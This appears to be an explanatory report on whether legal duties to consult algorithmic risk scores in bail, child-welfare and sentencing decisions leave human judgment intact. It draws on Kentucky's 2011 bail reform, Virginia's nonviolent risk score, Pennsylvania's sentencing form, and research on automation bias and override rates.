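# Legal duties to consult a risk score, and whether human oversight survives them

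## What a duty to consult a score is, and how to tell whether the human still decides

A risk score is a number or level, such as "moderate risk", that a formula or statistical model assigns to a person or case. Courts use these scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and child welfare agencies use them to estimate whether a child is in danger. Most scores come from a simple points checklist or a regression. Some statutes, regulations and agency policies impose a duty to consult, which requires an official to obtain the score, or to look at it, before deciding. The decision formally remains the official's, and several laws, including the European Union's AI Act, rely on a human in that position as a safeguard against a faulty system.

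A judge might take a phone call one evening about a man the police arrested that afternoon. A court officer reads out the charge, the man's record and the words "moderate risk", then adds that the guidelines favor release without money bail. The judge has a few minutes to decide and may lawfully release the man or set bail. The score, "moderate risk", is a prediction, while "release without money bail" is a recommendation, an action that somebody has attached to the score. Data alone cannot establish that moderate risk should mean release, because that depends on how many missed hearings a community will accept to keep people out of jail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, treats a recommendation as a policy choice added to a prediction, and points out that many recommendations can fit the same prediction.

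The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to their judges, illustrates the division. It combines the defendant's age with eight facts about criminal history to produce a number from 1 to 6 for the risk of failing to appear, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for violence. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that these scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework for turning them into advice about release and bail. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore receive different recommendations because they were arrested in different counties.

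A default goes further by making the recommendation take effect unless the judge acts to stop it. If the judge on the telephone hangs up without deciding, the man stays in jail, whatever the guidelines recommend. The recommendation would be a default if the jail could release everyone with a low or moderate score unless a judge ordered otherwise.

### Degrees of compulsion

An override is a final human decision that differs from the recommendation. Duties to consult vary a good deal in how difficult they make one. In rough order of strength, a rule may provide that:

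1. Someone must produce the score. It goes into the file, and nobody has to read it.
2. The decision-maker must look at the score, or at the record that carries it, before deciding.
3. Whoever overrides the recommendation must say or record why (a duty to give reasons).
4. The recommendation is the default.
5. Whoever wants to override must first get a supervisor's approval.

In every one of these arrangements the human has the last word in law. What changes is the price of using it.

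Some scores do not compel any decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied a selective American university whose admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The university set no threshold, so no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. For 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which of two equally accurate models scored each application. The two models put more than 70% of applicants in different score bands, but applicants given the more favorable score were hardly more likely to be admitted. This suggests that experts can give a bare score fairly little weight, although the experiment compared one score with another and so cannot show what would have happened if officers had seen no score.

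The child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a statistical model that scores each family from 1 to 20. County policy labels a call a "mandatory screen-in" when the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18. A call worker may still decline to send an investigator, but only with a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff investigated 66% of the calls with this label and overrode the label on the rest.

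The order above describes formal strength, which need not match practical strength. Requiring a supervisor's approval constrains little if the supervisor approves every request. A duty to give reasons may constrain very little if ticking a box satisfies it, but a great deal if a hostile superior reads the reasons. Real rules also combine these degrees. Kentucky's 2011 bail reform required judges to consider a risk level and also attached a recommendation to it, so Albright had to separate the two before attributing any change in bail decisions to either.

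### Automation bias and its opposite

The usual worry about such duties is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. The classic experiments come from aviation research in the late 1990s. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target and watched a set of gauges on a simplified flight display. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those six instructions.

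A follow-up with 144 students bears more directly on legal safeguards. Skitka gave some students a partner to help watch the display, put the word "Verify" beside the aid's instructions for some, and told others that they must check every instruction against the gauges. None of these measures reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of false instructions they obeyed, but not the number of events they missed. These results give reason to doubt safeguards such as a second signature or a line in a manual requiring staff to verify the output.

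A newer experiment with current AI, *Bias in the Loop*, had a similar result. Its 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. They corrected wrong figures less often when a correction took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of AI. A duty to give reasons for overriding a score adds effort to overriding it but not to following it. The duty may be intended only as record-keeping, but this finding gives some reason to expect that it will also reduce the number of overrides.

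How much of this applies to professionals is less certain. Students and paid online participants have little at stake, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts performed tasks from their own jobs. But wrong advice can still mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 45.5% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct to win the readers' trust, so the figures measure how people respond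 to advice they have reason to believe.

People also err by trusting a tool too little. Algorithm aversion, as De-Arteaga and colleagues define it, is the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that the tool can be wrong. People often disregard good advice even when they haven't seen the tool make a mistake. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to rearrest. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the person adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence on courts and found that judges often override scores, that scores have at most modest effects on decisions, and that there is so far no sign that judges rely on them too heavily.

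The kind of task may account for part of the contrast. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the right answer, whereas research on aversion has mostly concerned forecasts of what people will do. Most of the scores that officials must consult are forecasts. Even so, we can't predict from the psychology alone whether a given duty will push a given group of officials toward the score or away from it, so we have to look at what they did.

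### Why agreement does not prove deference

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which staff decide as the score suggests, is the easiest figure to obtain, but it can't show by itself whether staff defer to the score. Deferring means adopting the score's answer when one's own judgment would have been different. If a county's staff agree with the score in 95% of cases, they may have reached the same answers without it, just as two competent doctors agree about most patients without either necessarily deferring to the other.

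What is missing is a baseline. Let A0 be the share of cases in which people would have agreed with the score without seeing it, and A1 the share in which they agree after seeing it. Unaided, they would have disagreed in a share 1 − A0 of cases. Assume that nobody moves away from the score on seeing it. Then every case of agreement at the start is still one at the end, and the whole increase, A1 − A0, must consist of disagreements in which the person gave way. As a share of all the initial disagreements, that comes to

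(A1 − A0) / (1 − A0).

Experimenters call this quantity the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of decisions a user switched to match the system, divided by the number on which the two initially disagreed.

To tell how much a score changes people's decisions, we need to know how often they would have agreed with it anyway. Suppose they agree with it in 95 of 100 cases after seeing it. If they would have agreed in 85 cases anyway, the score reduced their disagreements from 15 to 5, so they gave way in two thirds of the cases where they had disagreed. If they would have agreed in 95 cases anyway, they gave way in none. The county's report would show 95% agreement either way. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes this point formally, stating that the probability that a judge responds to a recommendation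 is only a lower bound on how often the judge's decision matches it.

Real baselines are scarce because someone has to withhold the score in a comparable set of cases. Two randomized trials of the PSA did this. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) compared the bail decisions of a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the PSA's recommendation, both when the judge received it and when the judge did not. The judge's decision matched the recommendation about 70% of the time without it, and 5.6 percentage points more often with it. By the formula, the judge switched to the recommendation in about 19% of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed, far less often than an agreement rate of three in four might suggest. The standard error on the 5.6 points is 2.0, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 6% or as high as 32%.

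In the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues report, judges were far harsher than the recommendations, and the rate of agreement without the PSA was much lower. The trial's figures imply that judges agreed with the recommendations in about 42% of cases without the PSA and 48% with it, so they followed the recommendation in roughly a tenth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

The assumption that nobody moves away from the score is generous to the human. Some people may well react against it, as the work on aversion would lead one to expect. Suppose that a share m of those who would have agreed unaided switch to the opposite answer on seeing the score. The agreement rate then loses m × A0, and the share who gave way must have been larger than the formula indicates:

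(A1 − A0 + m × A0) / (1 − A0).

With A0 and A1 both at 95%, a 2% rate of contrary reactions would mean that people gave way to the score in 38% of their disagreements with it, although the overall agreement rate did not change. The simple formula therefore gives a minimum. Officials who have worked beside a score for years may also have learned its pattern, in which case hiding it for a week would not bring back the judgment they had before it was introduced.

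### Three tests

Human oversight here means a person's real ability to notice that a system is wrong and act on it. Three questions help establish whether a duty to consult a score has left that ability intact.

1. Do people override at all?
2. Do overrides fall where the score is wrong?
3. Can a person override without being punished for it?

Overrides are the easiest evidence to check and the weakest. An override rate near zero is a reason for suspicion, but it can also occur because officials would have agreed with the score anyway. A high rate does not establish that anyone is exercising judgment, because an official who ignored the score and decided at random would also override it often.

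A better test of a safeguard is whether people override the score when it is wrong, but this is hard to measure. If a man is forecast to have a 20% chance of rearrest and the police arrest him, that does not show the forecast was wrong. Courts also learn how a defendant would have behaved on release only if they release the defendant, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. In Allegheny County, a computer fault fed incorrect inputs to the model for a time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have been. Staff investigated 66% of all "mandatory" calls and 57% of those that had received the label by mistake. The staff, who could still consult the underlying records, were catching some of the errors, though they investigated over half of the mislabeled families, a number of them no doubt for good reasons unrelated to the model. The people in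 Berger and colleagues' datasets also distinguished between correct and incorrect AI answers, but weakly. When the AI contradicted them, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right.

Counting overrides cannot answer the question about punishment. The answer depends on the blame a decision-maker expects if the decision turns out badly, which could mean a lawsuit, discipline, bad press or a lost election. Albright bases a model of bail judges on this expected blame, and the model applies well beyond bail. An official may know that a score is wrong and follow it anyway because doing so is safer for the official. Evidence for this comes more from disciplinary rules, court judgments and interviews than from decision data.

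None of the three tests measures whether decisions are good. Deference can improve outcomes where the score is better than the person. In Skitka's first experiment, the students with the fallible aid missed events that the others caught, but responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. If most of the judges had deferred more, bail decisions would have been more accurate, but whatever oversight those judges were providing would have been reduced.

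In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA's recommendations mechanically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own, largely by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Whether oversight is lost is therefore a separate question from whether decisions get worse, and which matters more depends on the law's purpose. A legislature that adopts a score to reduce detention may count deference to it as success, but deference can't count as success under a law that promises people a human decision, even if the score is accurate.

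## Kentucky bail: a law that recommended release for low and moderate scores

Kentucky's legislature attached a recommendation to a score that its courts were already using, so the state is the best place to study the effect of a recommendation by itself. In response to a sharp rise in the number of people behind bars there between 2000 and 2010, the Kentucky General Assembly passed *House Bill 463*, a criminal justice law of about 150 pages that took effect on June 8, 2011. One part of it dealt with money bail, a sum that a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Fayette County who could not pay the $7,500 bail that a judge set in 2018 and spent the next 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

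### What the law required

*Pretrial release and bail options*, a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), applies to defendants who pose a low risk of flight, are likely to appear for trial and are not likely to endanger others. For them, "the court shall order the defendant released" on recognizance or on an unsecured bond. Recognizance is a promise to return, and an unsecured bond costs the defendant nothing unless he breaks its terms. If the risk is moderate, the court "shall release the defendant under the same conditions" but must also consider electronic monitoring, drug testing or closer supervision. The section gives no instruction about high-risk defendants. A separate provision, *Judicial guidelines for pretrial release of moderate-risk or high-risk defendants*, left the state's Supreme Court to write guidelines for them, which judges must consider.

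Although the section used the word "shall," in practice it worked as a recommendation that a judge could decline. It left the court to judge whether a defendant was a flight risk or a danger, and did not define low risk by any number of points. A judge who disagreed with the checklist could therefore find that the defendant was a flight risk or a danger. Another section, *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond* (2013), allows a court to refuse such a release "in the exercise of its discretion" if it would not reasonably assure the defendant's appearance.

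The law required very little of a judge who declined the recommendation. The bill's section on release did not require written reasons for an ordinary decision to set money bail for a low-risk defendant, although the bill required them in three other situations. Defendants held on bail earn a credit of $100 for each day in jail, and a court that refuses to release someone whose credit has covered the bail must explain why in a written order. The Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) impose the same duty on a court that refuses to release a defendant facing certain lesser drug charges. *Pretrial Release and HB463* (Preston, 2011), a guide for the state's public defenders, lists a third requirement, which accompanied a cap on bail for misdemeanors without injury or sexual contact. Courts had to give written reasons when they denied release because they found the defendant to be a flight risk or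 a danger.

The duty to consult the score was also less explicit at first than later accounts suggest. The bill defined a "pretrial risk assessment" as a validated, research-based tool, but the section on release did not mention it. Preston still read the bill to mean that "Use of the assessment tool is required." The legislature made the duty explicit a year later. Under the amended section, *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, in effect since July 12, 2012, the court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment" of any defendant whom court staff can interview and identify.

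Preston expected the law to reduce detention considerably if courts applied it as written, but expected that some would not. Courts that kept their old practices would be breaking or bending the new law, unless they were already generous with release. A warning sign would be a judge who had always set bail at $5,000 for an offense and suddenly began setting it at $25,000, so that the daily credit would take five times as long to cover it. Preston advised defense lawyers to appeal early and often.

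### A checklist and a telephone call

The state's pretrial services agency built the score, called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment (KPRA), by fitting a regression to its own court records. The agency's officers used it as a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A defendant got seven points for being charged with a new offense while another case was pending, three for a prior escape conviction, and two each for a missed court date, a misdemeanor record, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and having no verified local address. The remaining items added one point each. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high.

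A man with a job and a verified address would score 13 points, the top of the moderate range, if he also had a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), some misdemeanor convictions (2) and a drug history (2). One old felony conviction would add a point and make him high risk. The judge would not know how close he was to high risk, because officers reported the risk level but not the points.

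Albright describes how judges made bail decisions. After police booked a defendant into jail, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, worked out the risk score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours. The officer described the defendant and the alleged incident, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the line, and no prosecutor had yet reviewed the charge. From June 2011 the officer also had to give the risk level, which had been optional, and the law recommended release for everyone with a low or moderate level. A judge had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

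### Why this is a natural experiment

Courts usually start receiving a score and a recommendation at the same time, so researchers can't tell which one changed judges' decisions. Kentucky's judges had had access to the KPRA since 2006. The state last adjusted the points on March 18, 2011, and replaced the tool with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013. Between those dates, a defendant with a given history would have received the same score whether the police arrested him before or after the law took effect. In June 2011, the law added a recommendation for defendants who scored below 14 points. High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after the law, so their bail decisions can indicate what would have happened to other defendants without one.

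The legislature had asked for a large change. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only about a third of cases. The legislature chose as a matter of policy to cover scores below 14. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching what judges were already doing would have covered only scores below 4.

### A model of the judge's incentives

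Albright sets out two theories of what a recommendation might do. In the first, it only conveys information. "Release is recommended" tells the judge that the score is low or moderate, which the judge already knows, so the judge's decisions should not change. In the second, the recommendation changes the consequences the judge faces for a mistake.

The model assumes that judges care about their reputations. If a judge releases someone without money bail and that person commits a crime or misses court, the release looks like a mistake and the judge takes the blame. If the judge sets money bail and the defendant pays it and then offends, the judge was at least seen to be strict, and the model sets the blame at zero. If the defendant can't pay, he stays in jail, which the judge also counts as a cost, although nobody can ever show that he would have behaved well outside. The judge compares the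 two expected costs and sets money bail when

cost of detention / blame for misconduct after release < probability of misconduct / probability that money bail leads to detention.

Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of being unable to pay bail. The judge's loss is 1 unit from detention and 10 from blame. The left side is 1/10, or 0.1, and the right side is 0.10/0.5, or 0.2, so the judge sets money bail. The judge's expected loss is 0.10 × 10 = 1 from release and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and the judge can point to this if things go wrong, which reduces the loss from blame to 4. The left side rises to 0.25, so the judge releases the defendant, knowing that his risk of misconduct hasn't changed.

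The same numbers show why a recommendation need not change the outcome for every defendant. With blame at 10, the judge sets money bail for any defendant whose chance of misconduct is above 5%. The recommendation lowers blame to 4, which raises that threshold to 12.5%. Only defendants between the two thresholds benefit. Those above 12.5% still get money bail, even if their level is moderate and the law recommends release.

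A recommendation to detain has the opposite effect. A judge would ordinarily release a defendant with a 4% chance of misconduct, because the expected blame for release is 0.4, less than the 0.5 the judge assigns to detention. But if the judge releases him against a recommendation to detain, any later crime will look like the result of ignoring a warning. If that raises the blame from 10 to 15, the expected blame becomes 0.6 and the judge would set money bail. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics complained in part that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

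McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, had already developed a more general theory in which a recommendation changes a decision-maker's preferences as well as beliefs. In that theory, a designer who thinks judges are too afraid of visible mistakes can use recommendations to offset that fear. Albright tested whether recommendations affect real decisions in any way beyond changing beliefs.

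### What happened to bail decisions

The data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. House Bill 463 also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. This could have changed the mix of people in jail, so Albright excluded the affected offenses.

The first design, differences-in-differences, compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk ones. Before the law, judges released 31% of the low and moderate group without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half. An earlier version by Albright estimated a rise of 10 to 15 points across the range of scores. The rise began as soon as the law took effect, a year before the amendment that added the risk assessment to the section on release, so the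 amendment can't have caused it. The main weakness is that the data cover less than three months before the law. The two groups' release rates were not diverging in that time, but that is a short period for judging a trend.

The second design, differences-in-discontinuities, uses only defendants near the line between moderate and high. Defendants with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 did not, though they differed little. After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. The recommendation does not explain that whole gap, because judges were also told that one group was "moderate" and the other "high", and those just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. But both differences already existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points.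 Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges released 16% of defendants with 14 points, so this is an increase of about 40%.

### The checks on the estimate

In both designs, part of the effect could come from the law making judges consult the risk level, which some may never have asked for before. Albright uses the line between low and moderate to measure how much this matters. Crossing it changes the label but not the recommendation, since the law recommends release on both sides. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges had always heard the label, the two effects should have been about equal. Their ratio, 0.80, suggests that judges used the level in about 80% of cases before the law.

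The 6.2 points at the upper line may therefore include a fifth of whatever the "moderate" label is worth there:

effect of recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of label.

The label's effect can't be more than 8.1 points, because four fifths of it can't exceed the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, or an increase of 30 to 40% in release for these borderline defendants. The calculation assumes that judges who hadn't been asking for the level would respond to it as the others did, and its inputs are imprecise. The estimate has also changed with each version of the study, from 50% in March 2024 to 40% in Albright's November 2024 version and then to the current 30 to 40%.

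A simpler check seems more persuasive. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanor charge and had no risk factors. Judges could see without a checklist that these defendants were low risk, so hearing the risk level added almost no information, even for a judge who had never heard it before. Release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points for this group, from a base of 66%.

Recommendations may have a similar influence elsewhere. Albright cites David Hausman's study of the American immigration authorities, whose release rates fell by half after their risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so this case, unlike Kentucky's, can't separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the predictions.

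### How often judges still set money bail

Even with this increase, judges departed from the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered. Adding 15 percentage points to a base of 31% gives a release rate of about 46% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. The switch fraction was about 15/69, or 22% of the cases where judges would otherwise have set money bail. Judges departed from the recommendation even more often near the cutoff. Before the law, they had released only 18% of defendants with a risk score of 13, and the estimated increase for this group was 10 percentage points.

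Kentucky's judges clearly kept their discretion by the first test of oversight, which is whether people override at all. Albright measured bail decisions, not what defendants did afterwards, so the results don't show whether judges overrode the recommendation in the right cases. Overriding was also unusually easy for judges, because it took only a few spoken words and the defendant bore most of the consequences.

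Kentucky's high rate of money bail has persisted. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reported that nearly 60% of the state's cases were subject to money bail, with wide differences between counties. The Kentucky Revised Statutes still contained the words "shall order the defendant released" in January 2025. In January 2026, three Democrats introduced a bill, the Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to pretrial release*, that would bring the advice closer to a rule by forbidding courts to detain assessed defendants on money bail unless the case met specified requirements.

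### Stevenson's earlier study and the fading of the effect

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson had studied the same reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which followed bail decisions over a longer period. The Intercept (2020) reports her main result: release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. This is close to Albright's later estimate of 15 points among nine tenths of defendants, which comes to 13.5 points among all defendants. But Stevenson found that the increase gradually faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

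Albright's data end in mid-2013, so they show only the law's early effect. It is less clear why that effect faded. Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, and the new score may have sorted defendants differently. Judges may also have learned that nobody was checking. Preston warned in 2011 that courts would need frequent appeals to apply the law consistently, but an appeal court has little to review when a judge can decline the recommendation in two words.

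Fewer people paid for their release, but not many more were released. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac examined reforms in Kentucky and in Virginia, whose sentencing score the next section covers. They concluded that the reforms had "little to no impact on incarceration rates" in either state. One likely reason is that some of the people Kentucky judges released without money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. The law saved these people money, which matters to a poor family, but their release did not reduce the jail population.

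Stevenson and Doleac also found "tremendous variation across judges" in how closely they followed the recommendations. The same recommendation can therefore produce unequal results for defendants with the same score. In the March 2024 version of the study, Albright found that the recommendation widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because Black defendants gained less from it. The main reason was that judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation.

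An invented example shows how this can happen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Two counties have 100 cases each, and both release 30% of defendants without money bail. In the first, 10 of the defendants are Black, and in the second, 50. After judges begin receiving a recommendation, those in the first county raise their release rate to 50%, and those in the second to only 35%. Across the two counties, white defendants are now released without money bail in about 45% of cases and Black defendants in 37.5%, up from 30% for both groups.

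Albright suggested that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt the recommendation gave them less political protection. The finding is consistent with that explanation, but those judges might have resisted the law for other reasons, such as local crime rates or courthouse habits. The April 2025 version omits the racial analysis.

### Is blame the reason?

The Kentucky results are strong evidence against the theory that recommendations only give judges information. If that theory were right, judges who already had the risk level should have made the same decisions as before. The results do not establish that blame changed those decisions. Albright claims only that the results are "consistent with" that explanation, and at least three others fit the same data.

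The simplest explanation is that judges obeyed the law. The statute said "shall", so even a judge unconcerned about press coverage might have released more people because the legislature had ordered it. Albright quotes a report that New York judges "routinely stated" they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Those judges could have been shifting blame to the legislature or accurately describing the law.

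The recommendation may also have carried some information. The KPRA's levels ranked defendants without giving probabilities, so a judge who heard "moderate" had to guess how dangerous that was. The judge might have lowered that guess after learning that the state considered moderate-risk defendants fit for release. But release also rose in obviously low-risk misdemeanor cases, where there was little to guess about, which counts against this as a full explanation.

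Finally, judges now had to give a reason for setting money bail, but not for following the recommendation. The reason took only a few words on the telephone, but judges were making these decisions in minutes, and even a trivial requirement can prompt someone to reconsider a habit.

Obedience and effort both affect what a judge prefers to do, given the same beliefs about the defendant. The data therefore support McLaughlin and Spiess's broader claim, that recommendations can affect preferences, more firmly than the specific explanation based on reputation. The later decline does not help distinguish between these explanations, since a judge's sense of obligation could fade as easily as the political cover.

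To isolate the effect of blame, a researcher would need blame to vary while the recommendation and its legal force stayed the same, and elections come close to providing this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections and found that, just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges had the same scores and advice all year, so public scrutiny is the natural explanation for the difference. This supports the reverse case in Albright's model, in which advice to detain makes release riskier for the judge. For Kentucky's advice to release, the blame explanation is plausible but still untested against the possibility that judges were following the statute.

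## Sentencing and pretrial scores in other American courts

Kentucky's judges set money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended release, and some judges elsewhere have departed from recommendations even more often. In Harris County, Texas, a federal court found that judges rejected the pretrial agency's release recommendations in as many as 66% of cases. A journalist who reviewed more than 1,500 Chicago cases in 2016 found that judges' decisions contradicted a new pretrial score 85% of the time. Yet *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said they always or often followed the recommendations.

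Override rates like these show that people do sometimes override the scores, which is the first requirement of oversight. Several courts have also produced evidence on why judges override scores and how well they do it. Nearly all of these courts' scores are points checklists, most with weights taken from a regression.

### Virginia's score for nonviolent offenders

Virginia was the first state to build a risk score into its sentencing guidelines. In 1994 its legislature abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To prevent prison overcrowding, it also told a new sentencing commission to develop a score to identify the safest 25% of drug and property offenders who would otherwise go to prison. The commission piloted the Nonviolent Risk Assessment in 1997 and extended it statewide in 2002. The checklist covers age, sex, previous felony convictions, previous incarceration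 and whether the offender was already under legal restraint, such as probation. Drug offenders can also get points for a juvenile record or a recent arrest.

Courts use the checklist only when the guidelines already recommend jail or prison, so it can't recommend anything harsher than the guidelines do. If the total falls below a cutoff, the checklist recommends an alternative such as probation, drug treatment or, for someone facing prison, a short jail term. Otherwise, the guidelines' recommendation stands.

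State law requires judges to consider the guideline worksheets, including the risk score, and to give written reasons for departing from the guidelines. But both the alternative and the original prison term comply with the guidelines, so a judge who declines the alternative does not have to explain why.

The score does help predict reoffending. When the commission retested it in 2012, 12% of the drug offenders it rated as lower risk had a new felony conviction within three years, compared with 44% of the other drug offenders. In fiscal year 2016, judges gave an alternative to 42% of the 3,396 people who scored low enough for the worksheet to recommend one, and to 23% of those above the cutoff. Individual judges' diversion rates for low-scoring offenders ranged from 7% to 85%.

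About a thousand other eligible offenders had no completed form on record, and judges diverted 40% of them. The figure would have been about 32% if this group had had the same mix of scores as the others and judges had treated it the same way. The comparison gives no sign that the worksheet made judges more lenient, but it is weak evidence because forms don't go missing at random.

In the winter of 2017–18, 85 of the state's 161 circuit judges answered a survey about sentencing. Eight in ten thought the risk of another crime should count in sentencing drug and property offenders, but only about half said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge admitted to paying the worksheets very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Seven in ten rated the local alternatives to prison as less than adequate, and one described a 13-week wait for a first mental health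 interview. Such a judge may accept that an offender is low risk but have no suitable program to send him to. Districts with more treatment used more alternatives, although Stevenson and Doleac (2018) point out that diversion was also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

Their brief compares sentences before and after the score went statewide. Judges diverted 34% of eligible offenders before and 33% after, and incarcerated 81% before and 82% after. If judges had followed every recommendation, the diversion rate could have risen by up to a quarter.

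Although these totals stayed flat, Stevenson and Doleac found in a 2019 version of their full study that the score lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low ones. The checklist was supposed to leave high scorers' guideline sentences unchanged, so some judges seem to have read the missing recommendation as a warning. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

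They attribute much of this to judges pursuing aims other than preventing reoffending. The score counts youth against an offender, and Pruss notes in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) that adhering to it would have lengthened young people's sentences. Judges were more lenient with the young than the score advised. They may still have accepted the forecast, since a judge can believe that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and also think that youth lessens the blame. Similarly, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing to predict at all, and choosing which outcome to predict, are value judgments. But the same discretion also led judges to give Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study's simulations suggest that strict adherence would have meant shorter sentences and less incarceration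 but slightly more reoffending, which is close to what the legislature had asked for in 1994.

### Pennsylvania's two words on a form

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk score for sentencing. The commission took a decade, partly because almost nobody wanted the score. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile. Critics said the score would reproduce racial bias, and probation officers said it would overload them with work. Staff told Pruss that the law required them to continue, so they removed the most disputed parts one at a time.

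Since July 2020, courts have had to consult the checklist that remains when they sentence someone after a trial or an open plea, except in drunk-driving cases. It gives defendants 0 to 18 points based on age, sex, prior convictions and similar facts, and classes them as low, typical or high risk for reconviction within three years. Judges see neither the points nor the risk level. A box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" is a recommendation that the judge order a pre-sentence report, which might support a different sentence.

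Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties. Only two said they consulted the box regularly, and neither could remember a case where it had affected the decision to order a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where the box was on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a score and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

Judges most often ignored the recommendation because it did not help them. They already had fixed habits about pre-sentence reports, and in the largest counties the reports often contained little that they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more. One judge refused to leave a defendant in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so." That is a reasoned objection, and it would hold even if every prediction were perfect. About half the judges also worried that a formula would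 keep them from seeing the defendant as an individual.

Pruss approached 86 judges, and most declined or didn't answer. Those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk scores than their colleagues, which makes the finding of general indifference more convincing. Judges also ordered reports about as often as before, according to the commission's own figures. Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms explains little of this, since a narrow majority of the judges favored using risk scores somewhere in the system, and one "cheerleader" for them preferred the county's own. Local habit, poor training and the compromises that left little on the form better explain why judges generally ignored what the legislature made the commission print on their paperwork.

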